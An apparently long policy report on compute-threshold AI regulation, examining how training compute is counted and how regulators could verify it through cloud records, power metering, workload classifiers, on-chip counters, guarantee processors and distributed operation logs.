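Pistillo and Villalobos propose regulating any student model distilled from a teacher model that was above the threshold. They also suggest a threshold ten times lower for models made by distillation and similar methods, but the factor of ten is weakly supported. One comparison they cite shows a 60 per cent reduction in compute, and another shows a fifty-fold reduction. They accept that most of the experiments behind such estimates were run for other purposes. Their rule about teachers is sounder and fits better with hardware records, since it depends on finding one large run and showing that its outputs were used in another run.

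Developers can also merge models by averaging or otherwise combining their weights. The Commission adds up the compute used to train all the merged models. Erben and colleagues mostly agree, but would count the compute of any common ancestor only once. They would also make an exception for separately trained models joined into a mixture of experts, counting only the largest model's compute. Ten models of 10^25 operations each would count as 10^25 in total, not 10^26. They concede that a developer could use this exception to hide compute, so the Commission's rule is safer.

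In a related technique, a developer trains a small model, adds new weights and continues training the enlarged version. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this takes 20 to 76 per cent less compute than training the larger model from scratch. Counting the compute from both stages together stops the developer from presenting them as separate small runs, but the total is still lower than for an equally capable model trained from scratch.

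### Does training compute still track risk?

Even an exact count of training compute may be a weaker indicator of a model's dangers than it once was. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, when the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute and indicated capability fairly reliably. Developers now get large gains from distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Some of these gains take very little compute. Erben and colleagues describe a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 per cent after extra training that used about 2 per cent of its original compute.

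Developers can also use more compute after training, by letting a model work longer on each answer or try many answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then match one trained with 10^26. They expect the cost of each answer to limit this. That is plausible for a product with millions of users, but less so for a company using a model on a few valuable problems.

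One proposed remedy is to convert the extra compute per answer into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. This would be hard to administer because the model would have no fixed total. The conversion rate varies between tasks, and a user can change the amount of compute per answer after release.

A more common response to these problems is to revise the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing it twice a year and raising the EU figure to 10^26 so that it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This partly answers the objection about efficiency, because leading developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models, so the largest runs have remained a reasonable guide to the most capable models. It does not address small models with dangerous specialities, and a threshold low enough to include them would also include many harmless models.

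Regulators can handle those cases by pairing compute with other tests. The EU's Act lets the Commission classify a model as posing systemic risk even when it is below the threshold, and Casper and colleagues propose a separate threshold for a project's cost. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) and the law journal article both say that compute should serve only as a first filter.

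Because the counting rules are revised often, chips would need to record how many operations each job used and in what number format, rather than just a single running total. If a regulator decides in 2028 that abandoned runs or the training of a teacher model should count after all, it can recalculate earlier totals only if those operations were recorded separately. There would also need to be a way to combine the entries from thousands of chips, and the total that counts towards the legal threshold should be calculated outside the chip.

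## How much can a regulator check without new chip features?

When a developer rents chips, the company that owns them holds a good deal of evidence that a regulator with the right legal powers could obtain today. Much less is available when the developer runs its own data centre. Ansari concludes that domestic reporting and licensing can work with mechanisms that can be deployed now. He lists cloud providers' records, customer identity checks, software that recognises training, and the provider's power to cut a customer off. His conclusion is plausible for rented chips but weak for chips the developer owns.

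### What cloud providers already know

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) surveys the data that cloud providers collect. Billing records show which chips a customer had and for how long, and customers can hardly alter them. Providers also monitor power use and network traffic, and some record how busy each chip is. Customers can distort these readings by changing how their software runs, though this would probably slow it down. Providers generally do not look at a customer's code or data.

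Billing records give an upper limit on training compute. Suppose the developer that used 20,000 H100s for 100 days had rented them. At full 16-bit speed they could have performed 1.7 × 10^26 operations, so the bill is consistent with the reported 6.9 × 10^25 but also with a total above the 10^26 threshold. Exceeding the threshold would take a utilisation of about 59 per cent, just inside the usual range. For smaller customers, the same records can rule out a total above the threshold. A customer with 5,000 H100s could not have reached 10^26 in 100 days, even at full 8-bit speed.

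Identity checks connect these records to a legal person. Customers can fake much of what they enter on a form, but few rent enough chips for a frontier training run, so providers could investigate those few thoroughly. Heim and colleagues point to banks, which trace the ultimate owners of high-risk clients.

Providers could also check that a customer has permission for a large run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers notify a government before such a run, and providers confirm the notice before granting access to the chips. Under a licensing law, the provider would ask for the permit instead. This is probably the most useful thing a provider can do, because it happens before the run starts. It would not show whether the run later exceeded its permit, but the provider could end access once the customer had used the approved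 amount of chip time.

### Chip purchases, electricity and site visits

When a developer owns its chips, the regulator can start by tracking chip sales. Fewer than two dozen factories were making advanced chips in 2023, so a registry of sales and transfers is manageable, and Ansari rates such a registry as near-term. The regulator could then compare purchases with the developer's declared inventory, though this would not show what any chip was doing. The comparison would expose the 30,000 undeclared chips in the earlier example, unless the developer had acquired them through another company or kept them abroad.

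A regulator can also check the inventory against electricity use. A rack of 72 chips in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). If an operator left 30,000 of these chips out of its inventory, about 80 to 95 megawatts of its electricity use would be unexplained, which is hard to hide from a power company. The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use.

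During a site visit, an inspector can count chips and look at the software they are running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a way to keep checking after the visit. The inspector records the chips' power use while reviewing the code, then leaves and monitors only whether power use stays close to that baseline. This should work best for a developer that serves the same model for months, because every new model or software update could change the baseline and require another visit.

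### A developer that misreports its own data centre

Suppose a developer owns 50,000 chips and declares all of them. Over 100 days, the chips perform 1.73 × 10^26 operations. The developer reports that 80 per cent of these operations served users and 20 per cent, about 3.5 × 10^25, trained a model. In fact, training the model took 80 per cent, about 1.38 × 10^26 operations.

| Evidence | What the regulator would find | Why it doesn't expose the false report |
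|---|---|---|
| Cloud records and customer checks | Nothing | The developer rents from nobody |
| Chip purchases | 50,000 chips, as declared | The false report gives the right number of chips |
| Monthly electricity use | A busy data centre | Training and serving can draw similar amounts of power |
| A site visit | Chips running the declared software that day | The developer can change the software afterwards |
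| Scheduling logs | 80 per cent of chip time marked as serving | The developer keeps the logs |

Hourly electricity data would help a little. Training runs draw nearly constant power for days or months, while the power used to serve models to users rises and falls with demand. But a company can run other work when demand is low, so steady power use is a reason to ask questions and only weak evidence of training.

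Sales records may be a better check, because customers hold copies. If the developer's model uses 50 billion weights per token, serving takes about 10^11 operations per token. The claimed 80 per cent would then be roughly 14 trillion tokens a day, and the true 20 per cent would be 3.5 trillion. A regulator that found sales of only 3 trillion tokens a day would want an explanation. The developer might have one, since chips often run less efficiently when serving users than when training, and its own staff may use the model heavily. It might also say the model was generating synthetic data, though that work would usually count towards the next model.

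Heim and colleagues recognise that cloud oversight works poorly when the developer and the provider are the same company, or close partners, because both gain from a false report. They suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for these cases. Many AI developers already run their own data centres, so the gap is large.

### Can a classifier tell training from serving?

Workload classification means inferring what chips are doing from signals such as power use and network traffic. If the developer could not falsify these readings, workload classification would expose the 80/20 report directly.

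The usual evidence that it works is a figure of 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures, from data collected on MIT's Supercloud cluster. Ansari cites this as accuracy in identifying AI training, but the experiments tested whether classifiers could tell which kind of neural network a chip was training. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, ran and labelled 3,430 jobs, all of them training runs. Their best classifier got 93 per cent right, using readings such as temperature, memory use and power. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised this above 95 per cent by processing the same data differently.

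These classifiers never had to distinguish training from serving, and nobody was trying to fool them. The workloads ran on V100s, which are now several generations old. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Three studies from 2026 tested whether training can be detected when it is deliberately disguised as other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, sampled once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time about whether a chip was training. They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. It detected every disguise it had been trained on, but only between 43 and 87 per cent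 of new ones designed by someone who had studied its inner workings. Training spread over several chips was harder to hide, with at least 99.6 per cent detected, though the largest test used only eight chips.

The classifier also mistook other work for training about 3 per cent of the time. In a data centre with 40,000 chips used only to serve users, it would wrongly flag about 1,200 chips at any moment. A regulator would have to look for patterns across many chips and many hours, which should remove random errors but not errors caused by a type of serving that always resembles training.

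This is strong evidence about a cloud customer, because the provider takes the readings. But Rahman and Tajdari state that their result holds for an owner only if the owner cannot tamper with the readings or replace them with false ones, and guaranteeing that would require new hardware protections.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables. An auditor could own such a probe. From five-second recordings, they separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. A detector not trained on the disguise being tested caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, until the researchers added a rule aimed at it. All the tests used a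 single H200. Fitting and guarding probes on 50,000 chips would be a much bigger undertaking, and the method would probably need continuous monitoring on site.

The study closest to the 80/20 case, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), examined whether one meter on the building's power supply could reveal that a data centre declared as serving users was mostly training a model. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm that serving does not produce. The detector follows the rhythm as it drifts and needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, far more than an ordinary electricity bill provides.

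The method caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of samples, but the method still caught at least 87 per cent of disguised runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, this disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same quality by 93 to 267 per cent. If that held at full size, the 1.38 × 10^26 hidden operations would produce a model no better than an undisguised run of 3.8 to 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold.

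That result comes from a simulated data centre, where the main job took 90 per cent of the AI chips' peak power, somewhat more than in the 80/20 case. Other work with a regular cycle can also set off the meter's alarm. Reinforcement learning may be a bigger problem, because much of it resembles serving and the meter might miss it.

### Splitting a run across cloud providers

A developer that rents chips could also divide a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among three providers, each of which would see only 4 × 10^25. It can train the parts one after another, moving the unfinished model from one provider to the next. Training at several sites at once is harder. Ansari cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents, but those models are small by frontier standards.

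Heim and colleagues argue that a threshold set just above the compute used for today's models makes it impractical to evade the threshold by splitting a training run among providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last, so a developer would need more than ten large providers to keep each share below the threshold. The argument works for a run of 10^27 operations but not for one of 1.2 × 10^26, which would need only two providers.

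A simpler defence is to make providers report customers even if they are well below the legal threshold. Each third of the run would occupy about 13,000 H100s for 90 days, and few customers rent on that scale. If every provider had to report any customer that could have performed 10^25 operations, the regulator could add up the totals and ask the developer what the chips were doing. Because the reports would go to the regulator, competing providers would not have to share customer data with each other, which could raise problems under competition law.

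This works only if identity checks can show that three accounts belong to one company, and only for providers the regulator can compel to report. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can rent data centres in other jurisdictions, and a domestic regulator may never see those data centres' records.

### Are the existing mechanisms enough?

Ansari is referring to the EU's AI Act and the revoked US order, which relied on developers' own figures and required no permit to train. Existing mechanisms are clearly enough to operate such rules, but the 80/20 case suggests that they are often not enough to catch a false report.

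His ratings also support the conclusion less firmly than he words it. He lists customer identity checks among the mechanisms deployable now, but rates them near-term elsewhere in the paper. He considers workload classification deployable only where the people being monitored cooperate. He acknowledges that the ratings are his own reading of the literature, and he did not put them to a panel of experts. They are also a little out of date, since in April 2026 he could find no systematic test of classifiers against disguised workloads.

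Ansari accepts that the domestic mechanisms cannot govern hardware outside the cloud, including data centres that developers own. He rates physical inspection as usable in domestic regulation, with caveats, but leaves it out of his list of sufficient mechanisms. It probably belongs on that list, because the regulator has no independent provider to ask about these data centres.

A power meter owned by the regulator is the strongest addition that leaves the chips unchanged, and the regulator could seal it against tampering. Petrie and Aarne include outside measurement among the options for retrofitting existing hardware. If the simulated results hold up in a real data centre, a chip feature whose only purpose was to detect undeclared training would be hard to justify. But a meter could not show whether the run took 9 × 10^25 operations or 1.1 × 10^26, or which model was being trained.

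## How can a chip count its own operations?

AI chips on sale today already measure how busy their arithmetic circuits are. A short formula turns that reading into an operation count, probably to within 5 to 10 per cent for ordinary training. But the chips lack a total that the chip itself signs and that its owner can't pause or reset. For a national reporting rule, adding such a total matters more than making the count more accurate.

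### From the arithmetic circuits to a total

Nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, which NVIDIA's chips do in dedicated circuits called tensor cores. In one clock cycle, each processing block of an H100 can perform 4,096 16-bit operations in its tensor cores, against 256 32-bit operations in its ordinary arithmetic circuits. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a study by NVIDIA engineers, therefore watch only the tensor cores. Their method gives:

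operations = A × (f / f_max) × H × t

A is tensor activity, the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were working. The chip constantly adjusts its clock speed, f, to control power and heat, and f_max is the maximum clock speed. H is the peak rate from the earlier hardware formula, and t is the time in seconds. An H100 with 45 per cent tensor activity and a clock at 90 per cent of its maximum performs 0.45 × 0.9 × 9.89 × 10^14, or about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Each of the 20,000 chips in the earlier example runs at this rate, which comes to 3.5 × 10^19 operations per chip per day.

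Leaving out the clock speed can cause a sizeable error in the count. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, a guide to its monitoring software, shows a test on an A100, an older chip with a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second. Tensor activity was about 93 per cent, which implies 290 trillion operations per second at full clock speed. The test program measured only about 253 trillion, and a slower clock would explain the difference.

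The counter also has to be bigger than usual. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a 64-bit counter that counted every operation would overflow in about 13 hours. Petrie and Aarne allow 12 bytes (96 bits) for each chip's total, which is more than enough.

### Keeping the total through a restart

Most counters reset to zero when a chip restarts. According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, the energy total on its chips resets whenever the driver (the software a server uses to control the chip) is reloaded. The same document lists memory-error totals that persist, so NVIDIA evidently has some way to keep a lifetime count.

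The memory that holds the total must be hard to write to from outside. Petrie (2024) notes in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* that an owner can usually rewrite ordinary flash memory. Signing the stored record doesn't solve this, because the owner can save an old record and put it back later with its signature intact. Petrie suggests using fuses to make a counter that can only go up, but guesses that a chip may have just tens or hundreds of fuses to spare.

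That is too few fuses for an accurate total. With one fuse per 10^21 operations, a chip in the example would use 63 fuses in five years. But each chip takes 29 days to reach 10^21 operations, so a developer that restarted its chips every four weeks would never burn a fuse. The firmware could burn each fuse in advance, but then restarting all 20,000 chips once could inflate the total by up to 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the American threshold.

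A better option is to store the total off the chip. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each power-up begins a new session with a new identifier and a count of zero. If the chip signs a reading every hour and the regulator stores the readings, it doesn't matter that the chip loses them. The regulator could treat any gap as time spent at full 8-bit speed, so that a developer would never gain by withholding readings. A 20-minute restart would then add about 2.4 × 10^18 operations to an honest developer's total, equal to 100 minutes of normal work. For longer outages, the developer could provide repair records.

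Each reading also needs a date. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), a design note on guarantee processors, calls for a real-time clock covered by tamper detection. Regular readings mostly don't need a clock, because the random number that proves a report is new also dates it. The chip must have signed the report after the regulator sent the number and before the regulator received the reply. A trusted clock is still useful for chips with no outside connection, or for recording exactly when a run began.

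### What a chip could measure

O'Gara and colleagues do not settle which measurements are best for compute accounting. The main candidates differ considerably in how much they reveal about a developer's work.

| Measurement | Accuracy as an operation count | How an owner could falsify it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations by number format | Within about 5% in controlled tests, after corrections | Alter the software that reads the counters | How hard the chip worked, and in which formats |
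| Instructions | Good, if the meter knows the size of each instruction | Show the meter different code from what the chip runs | Potentially the model's design and training method |
| Clock cycles | An upper limit only | Interfere with the clock, though chips have several to compare | Little beyond hours of use |
| Memory and network traffic | Poor alone, useful as a cross-check | Move useless data, or reorganise the work | Possibly the model's architecture and how the chips share the work |
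| Power | Poor alone | Change number formats, data values or clock speed | The broad type of work |

Converting a count of tensor instructions into operations requires the right multiplier, because each instruction performs thousands of operations and the number varies. It was 8,192 on NVIDIA's 2017 Volta chips. The standard 16-bit instruction on the next data-centre generation, Ampere, works out at 4,096. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of smaller AI devices, multiplied its tensor readings from another Ampere chip by 2,048. A meter using the wrong multiplier could easily be off by a factor of two.

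Clock cycles are the simplest thing to count. Petrie's 2024 design uses them because every AI chip can count them and they closely track hours of use. An H100 completes 10^15 cycles in about a week, whether it is training at full speed or mostly waiting for data.

An advantage of estimating operations from power draw is that the regulator can own the meter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests multiplying power draw by the chip's energy efficiency, but acknowledges that the efficiency is hard to determine. Efficiency varies widely with the type of work. For the A100, *TokenJoule* (2026), an energy model for language models, uses 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 16-bit operation in the tensor cores and 12.97 in the ordinary circuits, more than 18 times as much.

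Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, estimated how much work a dishonest owner could hide from an inspector who checks declared work against energy use. The inspector has to accept any energy reading that the declared work could have produced, even at its least efficient. The owner can therefore run the declared work as efficiently as possible and spend the saved energy on hidden work. From measurements on A100s, they calculated a worst-case bound on hidden work of 1.16 times the most the machine could have done in the declared format over the whole period. That bound combines extremes that may not all be achievable at once, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy could still hide at least 0.41 times that maximum.

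The 20,000 H100s could perform 1.7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at full 16-bit speed. If the same fractions held for them, a fraction of 0.41 would be 7 × 10^25 hidden operations, which could raise the total from the declared 6.9 × 10^25 to about 1.4 × 10^26. With the most extra checks, including rerunning the declared work, the fraction fell to 0.059. That would leave room for only 10^25 hidden operations, and the total would stay below 10^26. So power measurements can support a chip's count, but they are a poor substitute for one unless the inspector can also rerun the work.

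### Existing performance counters

The cheapest meter would use counters already on the chip. Ansari reports that RAND, an American research organisation, found that the H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, network traffic and power, and that manufacturers could adapt these counters for governance.

NVIDIA's developer tools can count operations by number format, but they slow the program down, and engineers use them on one job at a time. The software for continuous monitoring reports the average percentage of each circuit in use over an interval, by default once a second, and someone still has to convert those percentages into operations.

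The owner also controls the readings. Collecting them requires administrator rights on the server, and one command pauses collection for every chip that the monitoring program covers. The command has a legitimate use, because developer tools need the same counters. While collection is paused, the software returns blanks. On chips that can't collect every measurement at once, the software samples them in turn and may return zeros if queried too often. A regulator would have to treat these blanks and zeros as missing data, not as evidence that the chip was idle.

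NVIDIA already offers chips that can sign a report and software that tracks their usage, but it hasn't combined the two. Its Fleet Intelligence service became generally available in May 2026, as Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported, and is free to owners of its data-centre chips. A program on each server sends in usage readings, including tensor activity. The service also runs a daily attestation check on the chips' firmware and settings. As NVIDIA describes it, the usage readings come from the program on the server, not from the signed evidence. An owner who fed that program false readings could therefore report a busy chip as idle and still pass the attestation check. Installing the service is also optional, and the signed checks work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

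To make this a proper meter, NVIDIA would need to move the counting into the chip's firmware. The firmware would read the counters directly, keep a running total and include it in the chip's signed report. Petrie and Aarne note that each NVIDIA chip reportedly contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, one of which has access to everything on the chip, so the necessary parts probably exist. The owner could still reset the count by cutting the power, but the hourly readings would expose this. Secure boot and attestation would protect the counting code.

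Ansari considers this the weakest of the three designs against a determined cheat, because the counters were meant for debugging and can be accessed through firmware interfaces. He still suggests it for near-term domestic regulation where cloud providers cooperate. It also seems reasonable for companies that run their own chips, if they are unlikely to attack the firmware.

### A guarantee processor beside the chip

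The second design assigns the counting to a guarantee processor, a separate chip that outsiders can audit. It is much simpler than an AI chip, and its makers could publish its whole design without revealing the AI chip's secrets. It holds its own signing key and could sign either the total or a statement that the total is below some limit, keeping the rest of the workload private.

A separate processor doesn't automatically give a more accurate count. Petrie and Aarne's detailed design for adding up operations assumes that the processor can already keep a count for its own AI chip, using performance counters, power readings or the code the chip runs. If the processor relies on the counters, its count will include their errors. The benefit is then that the processor, rather than the AI chip's firmware, keeps and signs the total.

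An interlock, which puts the guarantee processor on the data path, allows an independent count. In outline, it could work like this:

1. The server sends the AI chip a task, such as multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix. The task passes through the interlock.
2. The guarantee processor reads the sizes and adds 2 × M × N × K operations to its total. Two matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 take about 1.1 × 10^12.
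3. It recalculates a random part of the answer and compares this with the AI chip's result, in case the chip did something other than the declared task.
4. When the regulator asks, it signs the total.

The recalculation need not take much computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a guarantee processor with 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power could check the work of one of the chip's 192 processing blocks. They also estimate that a log of the tasks would grow by about 10 kilobytes a second, or 0.9 gigabytes per chip per day. The processor could summarise the log as it goes or keep it for an auditor. In a mixture-of-experts model, the data determines which sub-networks run, so the developer can't declare all the tasks in advance and would have to declare each one as the chip performs it.

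The guarantee processor's location affects how much it can check. It has the best access inside the AI chip, but only the manufacturer can put it there. A replacement network card would be easier to install and would have access to data moving between servers, though normally not to the instructions a server sends to its own chips. A plug-in card could read the AI chip's memory, but NVIDIA's current confidential computing mode blocks such access. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures only power.

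Ansari calls it an open question how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate one part of that overhead, encryption. Encrypting an H100's traffic over its connection to the server would take computing power equal to about 0.5 per cent of the chip's own, and encrypting all its memory traffic would take about 11 per cent. On those figures, the overhead looks acceptable for an interlock near the network but high for one between the chip and its memory.

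### Thousands of small security blocks

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes scattering thousands of tiny circuits across the chip. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. Most of each circuit checks digital signatures. Every circuit controls a small but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data.

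Each block works like a prepaid electricity meter. Its allowance of operations is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, the chip's owner sends this to the regulator, and the regulator returns an operating licence signed for that number. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation it lets through. The design's main purpose is to make the block stop working when the allowance reaches zero.

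The blocks would make a poor meter for reporting. They hold only the regulator's public key, so a thief has no secret to extract, but without a private key they can't sign a total. The regulator would have to add up the allowances it had issued, which gives only an upper limit on use. The blocks also count uses of whatever function they control, so a block that controls data routing counts packets, and the number of arithmetic operations per packet depends on the workload.

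Administering the licences would also take considerable work, even if it were fully automated. Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two operating licences per block per day, so 20,000 chips would need 40 million licences a day.

The design handles restarts well because cutting the power erases any unused allowance, so the owner gains nothing from a reset. A regulator could use this feature without the blocks by having the firmware draw on an allowance of clock cycles issued in advance, as in Petrie's 2024 design.

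### Where the errors come from

A chip processes matrices in fixed-size tiles and pads the edges with zeros, so it performs more operations than the mathematics requires. Pedersen and colleagues measured this excess on H100s and Blackwell-generation GB200s. For matrices of at least 4,096 by 4,096 with well-chosen sizes, the excess averaged 2 to 3 per cent and peaked at about 9 per cent. For awkward sizes, it averaged about 5 per cent and peaked at 12 per cent. The excess can be over 50 per cent for very small matrices, but large training runs rarely use them.

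Number formats can cause much larger errors. A meter that assumed 16-bit arithmetic throughout would record only half the operations of an 8-bit run, which would favour the developer. NVIDIA's monitoring software already separates integer, half-precision and double-precision matrix work, which helps. But the hardware doesn't always use the format a programmer chooses. For example, NVIDIA's mathematics library sometimes runs calculations in one format largely on circuits meant for another.

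Sparsity can cause a similar error. Manufacturers often quote a peak rate that includes the operations a chip skips, and a meter using that rate would report twice the work done. The meter should therefore record whether the chip was in sparse or dense mode.

Counting only tensor core operations misses arithmetic done elsewhere on the chip, which is negligible in normal training. A developer could deliberately move work to the ordinary circuits, but on an H100 these are only a sixteenth as fast as the tensor cores, and according to figures for the A100, they use far more energy per operation.

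Chips also fail during long runs, and a failed chip can't sign a final reading. If 1,000 of the 20,000 chips failed at random times and the regulator collected readings only at the end, it would lose about 2.5 per cent of the total. With daily readings it would lose less than 0.1 per cent. A replacement chip's counter may already include operations from earlier work, so the regulator also needs a reading on the day the chip is installed.

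### How large are the measured errors?

No published study appears to have checked a counter-based total for a complete frontier training run against an independently known figure. The best evidence comes from Pedersen and colleagues, who tested matrix multiplications of known size on H100s and GB200s in four number formats. After correcting for padding, their estimate of utilisation was within 2 percentage points of the true figure. For a chip running at 40 per cent utilisation, that is an error of up to 5 per cent of the true figure.

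Across 608 real training jobs, the utilisation measured by the counters had a correlation of 0.78 with the utilisation the jobs reported. Some of the disagreement came from errors in the reported figures. One job on 288 chips reported 54.27 per cent utilisation when the counters showed 25.58 per cent, because its software used the wrong formula for the model's design. With the same error, an honest developer whose chips had performed 5 × 10^25 operations would report 1.06 × 10^26. Only about a fifth of the workloads on NVIDIA's clusters reported utilisation at all, so a regulator can't assume that good internal records exist.

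*TokenJoule* offers some further reassurance about counter readings. Its predictions of chip activity, covering matrix operations and memory traffic together, differed from the readings by an average of 3.3 per cent on A100s and 6.6 per cent on H100s. The 151 test runs included both training and serving, but they were small, with models of up to 30 billion weights. Agreement between the two methods also doesn't prove that either is right.

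### How accurate does a domestic meter need to be?

A regulator can deal with most of the error by requiring reports from developers whose readings fall slightly below the threshold. If a meter might read 10 per cent low, a run of 10^26 operations could show up as 9 × 10^25, so the duty to report should start at that reading. With a 30 per cent error, which is the tolerance the European Commission allows for developers' estimates, it would start at 7 × 10^25. Even that would be workable, because few companies train at this scale and those caught unnecessarily would only have to file a report.

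Penalties need more care, since a company could argue that the meter read high. The law could prevent this argument by basing the duty to report on the certified reading, much as households pay for the electricity their meter records. A company that failed to report a reading of 9.5 × 10^25 would then have broken the rule regardless of the exact number of operations. Training licences could also state the approved limit as a meter reading.

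The regulator should worry most about errors that all chips share. If each of 20,000 chips had an independent random error of 5 per cent, the errors would almost cancel out and the total would be off by less than 0.1 per cent. But a wrong conversion factor in the firmware would affect every chip equally. To catch this, an inspector could run a calculation of known size on a few chips and compare the readings with the known size. NVIDIA already supplies a program that generates test loads for checking its monitoring software.

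Even a signed count of clock cycles might be enough for a reporting rule. The regulator would assume that chips ran at full 16-bit speed, as it would with cloud billing records. About 11,700 H100s working for 100 days would then be counted as performing 10^26 operations, even if they ran at 40 per cent utilisation and performed only 4 × 10^25. Many more companies would have to explain their chip use, including some that only run models for users, and chips running 8-bit arithmetic would need a lower limit. This method is too crude for deciding who needs a training licence, so counting operations by number format is worth the extra engineering for that purpose. Accuracy within 10 per cent would be enough for both reporting and licensing, and existing counters can probably achieve it once the firmware keeps and signs the total.

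## How can counts from many chips be tied to one training run?

A regulator with a signed count from every chip still has to work out which operations went into which model. Petrie and Aarne have designed a way to do this automatically by attaching a record of the operations behind it to all the data a chip sends, but nobody has built it. For domestic regulation, simpler records of which chips worked together would probably be enough, as long as someone also checks what data enters the cluster.

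### Why adding up the totals fails

The sum of the chips' counts is usually too high, because developers use their chips for much more than final training runs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, the project behind the earlier example's run of 6.9 × 10^25 operations would use about 1.5 × 10^26. A regulator that compared the project's total with the American threshold of 10^26 would wrongly conclude that the model had crossed it. If the same fleet trained several models, the sum would be even further off.

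Letting the developer divide the total among its runs creates the opposite problem. A company could declare a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations as two unrelated, consecutive runs of 6 × 10^25. Petrie and Aarne note that ordinary accounting could miss this. The chips do much the same arithmetic whether a run starts from scratch or from the weights that an earlier run produced.

If the later run did start from those weights, California's SB 53 would add the compute of the two runs together. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The state's Department of Technology must also review the law's definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model meets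 it.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) offers a more general test, under which a computation belongs to a model's training compute if changing its result could have changed the model. The first half of a split run clearly passes. Read strictly, the test also includes a failed experiment that led researchers to change the design. The distributed count applies the test only to data, because chips can trace data but not what researchers learned.

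### How the distributed count works

Every chip needs an interlock on its data path that can count the chip's operations. The method then works like this:

1. The operator switches each chip off for long enough to clear its memory, then switches it on again.
2. The interlock creates a new session number and sets the count for that session to zero. The count rises as the chip works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every session it knows of and the latest count it has for each.
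4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions that are missing from its own log. Where both logs list the same session, it keeps the higher count.
5. When data leaves the cluster, such as the finished weights, it can carry a signed certificate containing the log. The sum of the entries is the number of operations that could have influenced that data.

The log has to list each source separately to avoid double counting. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The table compares a single running total on each chip with the separate entries in the log.

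| Event | A's running total | B's running total | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | 2,000 | 0 | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | 2,000 | 2,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | 2,000 | 3,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | 5,000 | 3,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

With running totals, chip A adds B's 3,000 operations to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000. This counts A's 2,000 operations twice, because B's total already includes them. The log gives the correct total of 3,000.

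The error would grow quickly in real training, where chips exchange results constantly. If two chips swapped running totals ten times without doing any new work, they would overstate the true figure about 500-fold. Keeping only the higher of the two totals would undercount the work. Two chips that each performed 1,000 operations on separate parts of a problem and then combined their answers would record a total of 1,000 operations instead of 2,000.

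The log is small. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session number and 12 for the count, so a log of a million entries takes up about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this minor next to the gigabytes of data that chips typically exchange. For the 20,000 chips in the earlier example, the log would start at about 560 kilobytes. Each time a chip restarts, the log gains an entry, but every chip could restart about 50 times before the log reached a million entries.

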